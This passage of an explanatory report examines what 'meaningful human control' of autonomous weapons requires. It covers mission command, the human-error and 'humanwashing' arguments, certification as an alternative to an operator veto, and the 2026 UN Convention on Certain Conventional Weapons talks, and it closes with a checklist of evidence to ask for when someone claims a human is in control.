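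Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is too limiting for military use because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them closely. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses "control" for the narrower job of overseeing how others carry out orders.

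The model describes fairly well how armies already work, and it puts responsibility on someone with the power to prevent a bad deployment. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A sergeant told to protect the base knows that this includes not shooting at its helicopters, even one that arrives from an unusual direction. The gun has only a sector, a list of target types and a classifier. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

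Replacing "control" with "command" also gives the operator no extra time or information. Instead, it requires the commander to show that they knew the gun's error rates for the base, weather and aircraft involved, and that something enforces the limits they set. If they can show both, the claim of human command is sound, and the manufacturer should say that the commander controls the risk in advance instead of citing the operator's ability to intervene.

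### Human error

Another reply is that people are a poor standard of comparison. Pilots and gunners sometimes attack their own side by mistake even when no automation is involved, and a tired operator may veto an attack that would have saved the base.

Some evidence suggests that adding a person can make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't.

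Some invented figures show how this could happen at the airbase. The gun labels 97 of 100 difficult tracks correctly, and the operator alone would get 90 right. When they work together, the operator overrules the gun ten times, correcting two of its three mistakes and spoiling eight correct labels. The pair gets 91 right, one more than the operator alone but six fewer than the gun. The operator's changes might still be worthwhile if the two corrected tracks were helicopters with crews on board and the eight mislabelled ones were cheap drones. Vaccaro's averages come mostly from tasks where mistakes don't differ in seriousness like this, so they can't establish whether adding an operator is worthwhile for weapons.

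Human error is a good reason to test whether the operator helps, but it does not justify keeping an ineffective operator and advertising them as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety without describing what the person does or whether it has any effect. They want anyone who hears the phrase to ask how the person affects decisions and what work has been done to show it.

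Their examples are mostly civilian, and they accept that the loop metaphor fits robots better than decision software, because commands travel back to the machine. The airbase gun has such a loop, since the operator's veto crosses a radio link and stops the turret. But a working link doesn't show that operators use the veto at the right moments.

Wilson and colleagues also describe how rules can encourage organizations to add a person who has little real control. European data protection law gives people certain rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid the corresponding duties by giving a person any role in the process. American weapons policy creates a similar incentive, because adding a quick click of approval might be enough to exempt a weapon from senior review. An official should be suspicious when an approval step is added late in a weapon's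 design and operators in trials almost never use it to refuse a target.

### Certifying the machine instead

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, accepts that people often can't intervene in time. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argues that requiring human control at the moment of attack gives people a task they are bad at. She would leave the strategic decisions about what to attack and why to people, and rely on strict certification for the final seconds, showing that the weapon performs at least as well as a person.

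Singapore's delegate said at the UN in September that an air defence operator facing threats that arrive within seconds is unlikely to have the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully. The delegate added that requiring operators to be able to do so throughout the operation would be impossible to put into practice.

Cummings's approach suits some weapons very well, because certification adds a lot and a supervising operator adds little. One example would be a ship's gun that defends against missiles flying at 700 metres a second. If its radar detects a missile at ten kilometres, the crew has about 14 seconds, which is less than the airbase operator needs for a veto. But the gun can be built to ignore anything slower than 500 metres a second, which includes every helicopter, and testers can check that limit thoroughly with a radar and a clock.

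The airbase gun doesn't have this advantage. Its targets fly at 50 to 100 metres a second and the base's helicopters at 50 to 75, so speed can't be used to tell them apart and the certificate would have to depend on the classifier. A convincing certificate would need the tens of thousands of clean flights calculated earlier. Until that evidence exists, the base needs the operator and must give them enough time and information to be useful.

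Certification must also make clear who is responsible. If the certified gun kills a helicopter crew, the people who signed the certificate and the commander who used the gun should be held responsible, as long as they understood what the certificate covered. That would satisfy the tracing condition better than blaming an operator who had no chance to act, and it would give the signatories a strong reason to read the test reports. But a certificate can become as meaningless as a veto button if nobody checks the work behind it, which is how the Nimrod's safety case failed.

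Given these three replies, an evaluator should look for control in different places but still needs to find it. A ship's crew may have real control through a certified speed limit, and a commander may have it through a restricted sector. A claim of meaningful control has little substance when the limits are loose, the certificate doesn't cover the conditions, and the operator is there mainly to make up for both problems.

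### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on elements of a possible agreement.

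In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. By the start of the group's last session, the draft also listed what this involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the four measures:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether legal and ethical requirements are met
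- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These minimums are sensible, but the airbase gun could meet all four even if its operators never stopped a wrongful attack in time. The list contains no deadline for deactivation and no requirement to show that people catch errors. The ICRC's delegate noted that the measures set no specific thresholds and called them a minimum baseline that states should not make optional.

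During the session's final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain also supported the change, and said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. On that view, the monitor that keeps the airbase gun within its sector counts as a measure of control. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human.

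Ireland wanted the text to say that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. This proposal, which Singapore objected to, would have come close to requiring a working veto. Several delegations also asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which he had left out of his latest suggestions. The two-attack cap suggested earlier for the airbase gun is such a limit.

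The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report retains a requirement for control and human judgment, along with measures on testing, risk and accountability, according to the chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

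The chair also said for the record that the definition of these weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition draws much the same line as the American directive between choosing a particular formation and choosing a class of targets, so it covers the hunting munition. Minutes later, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

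The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with this text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch had judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the group's progress. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward",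 while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

The compromise commits states to drafting something, which they had not managed before. But the countries that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028. Until then, anyone judging a weapon has to rely on national rules and the existing law of war. The UN text is a useful checklist, but a manufacturer who says a gun "meets the UN standard on human control" is citing a document that creates no legal duty and sets no figure for the gun to meet.

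### Questions to ask when someone says a human is in control

Outsiders rarely see the code or classified test reports, but they can ask what evidence exists and who has examined it. The last column lists answers that sound reassuring but prove very little.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control, and what exactly do they decide? | Operating procedures that name the person and each decision | "There is always a human in the loop" |
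| What does the weapon do if that person does nothing? | Logs from a trial in which the operator stayed silent | A description of the veto button |
| Can they act in time? | Times for the whole intervention, including the slowest cases, set against the time available | An average reaction time |
| What could tell them that the machine is wrong? | Trials with a poor camera picture, and a list of information sources that don't depend on the camera | A screenshot of the display in clear weather |
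| Can they stop one attack without shutting down the defence? | A demonstration during a simulated raid | "It has an emergency stop" |
| Do they change results for the better? | Veto rates for wrong and right attacks, from trials with planted errors | The total number of vetoes, or a survey of satisfied users |
| What happens when the link fails or the picture freezes? | Trials of each failure, including the moment when the link returns | The link's usual reliability |
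| If control comes from limits set beforehand, what enforces them? | Tests of the monitor, and a record of who can change the limits | A sentence in the manual |
| Did the commander know what the weapon was likely to do there? | Error rates for similar terrain, weather and traffic, with proof that the commander received them | A general legal approval |
| If a certificate replaces supervision, what does it cover? | The software version, conditions, number of trials and failures, and the name of the person who signed it | "Fully certified" |
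| Who answers for a wrongful attack, and could they have prevented it? | Written responsibilities for the developer, approving official, commander and operator, agreed before fielding | "The operator is responsible" |
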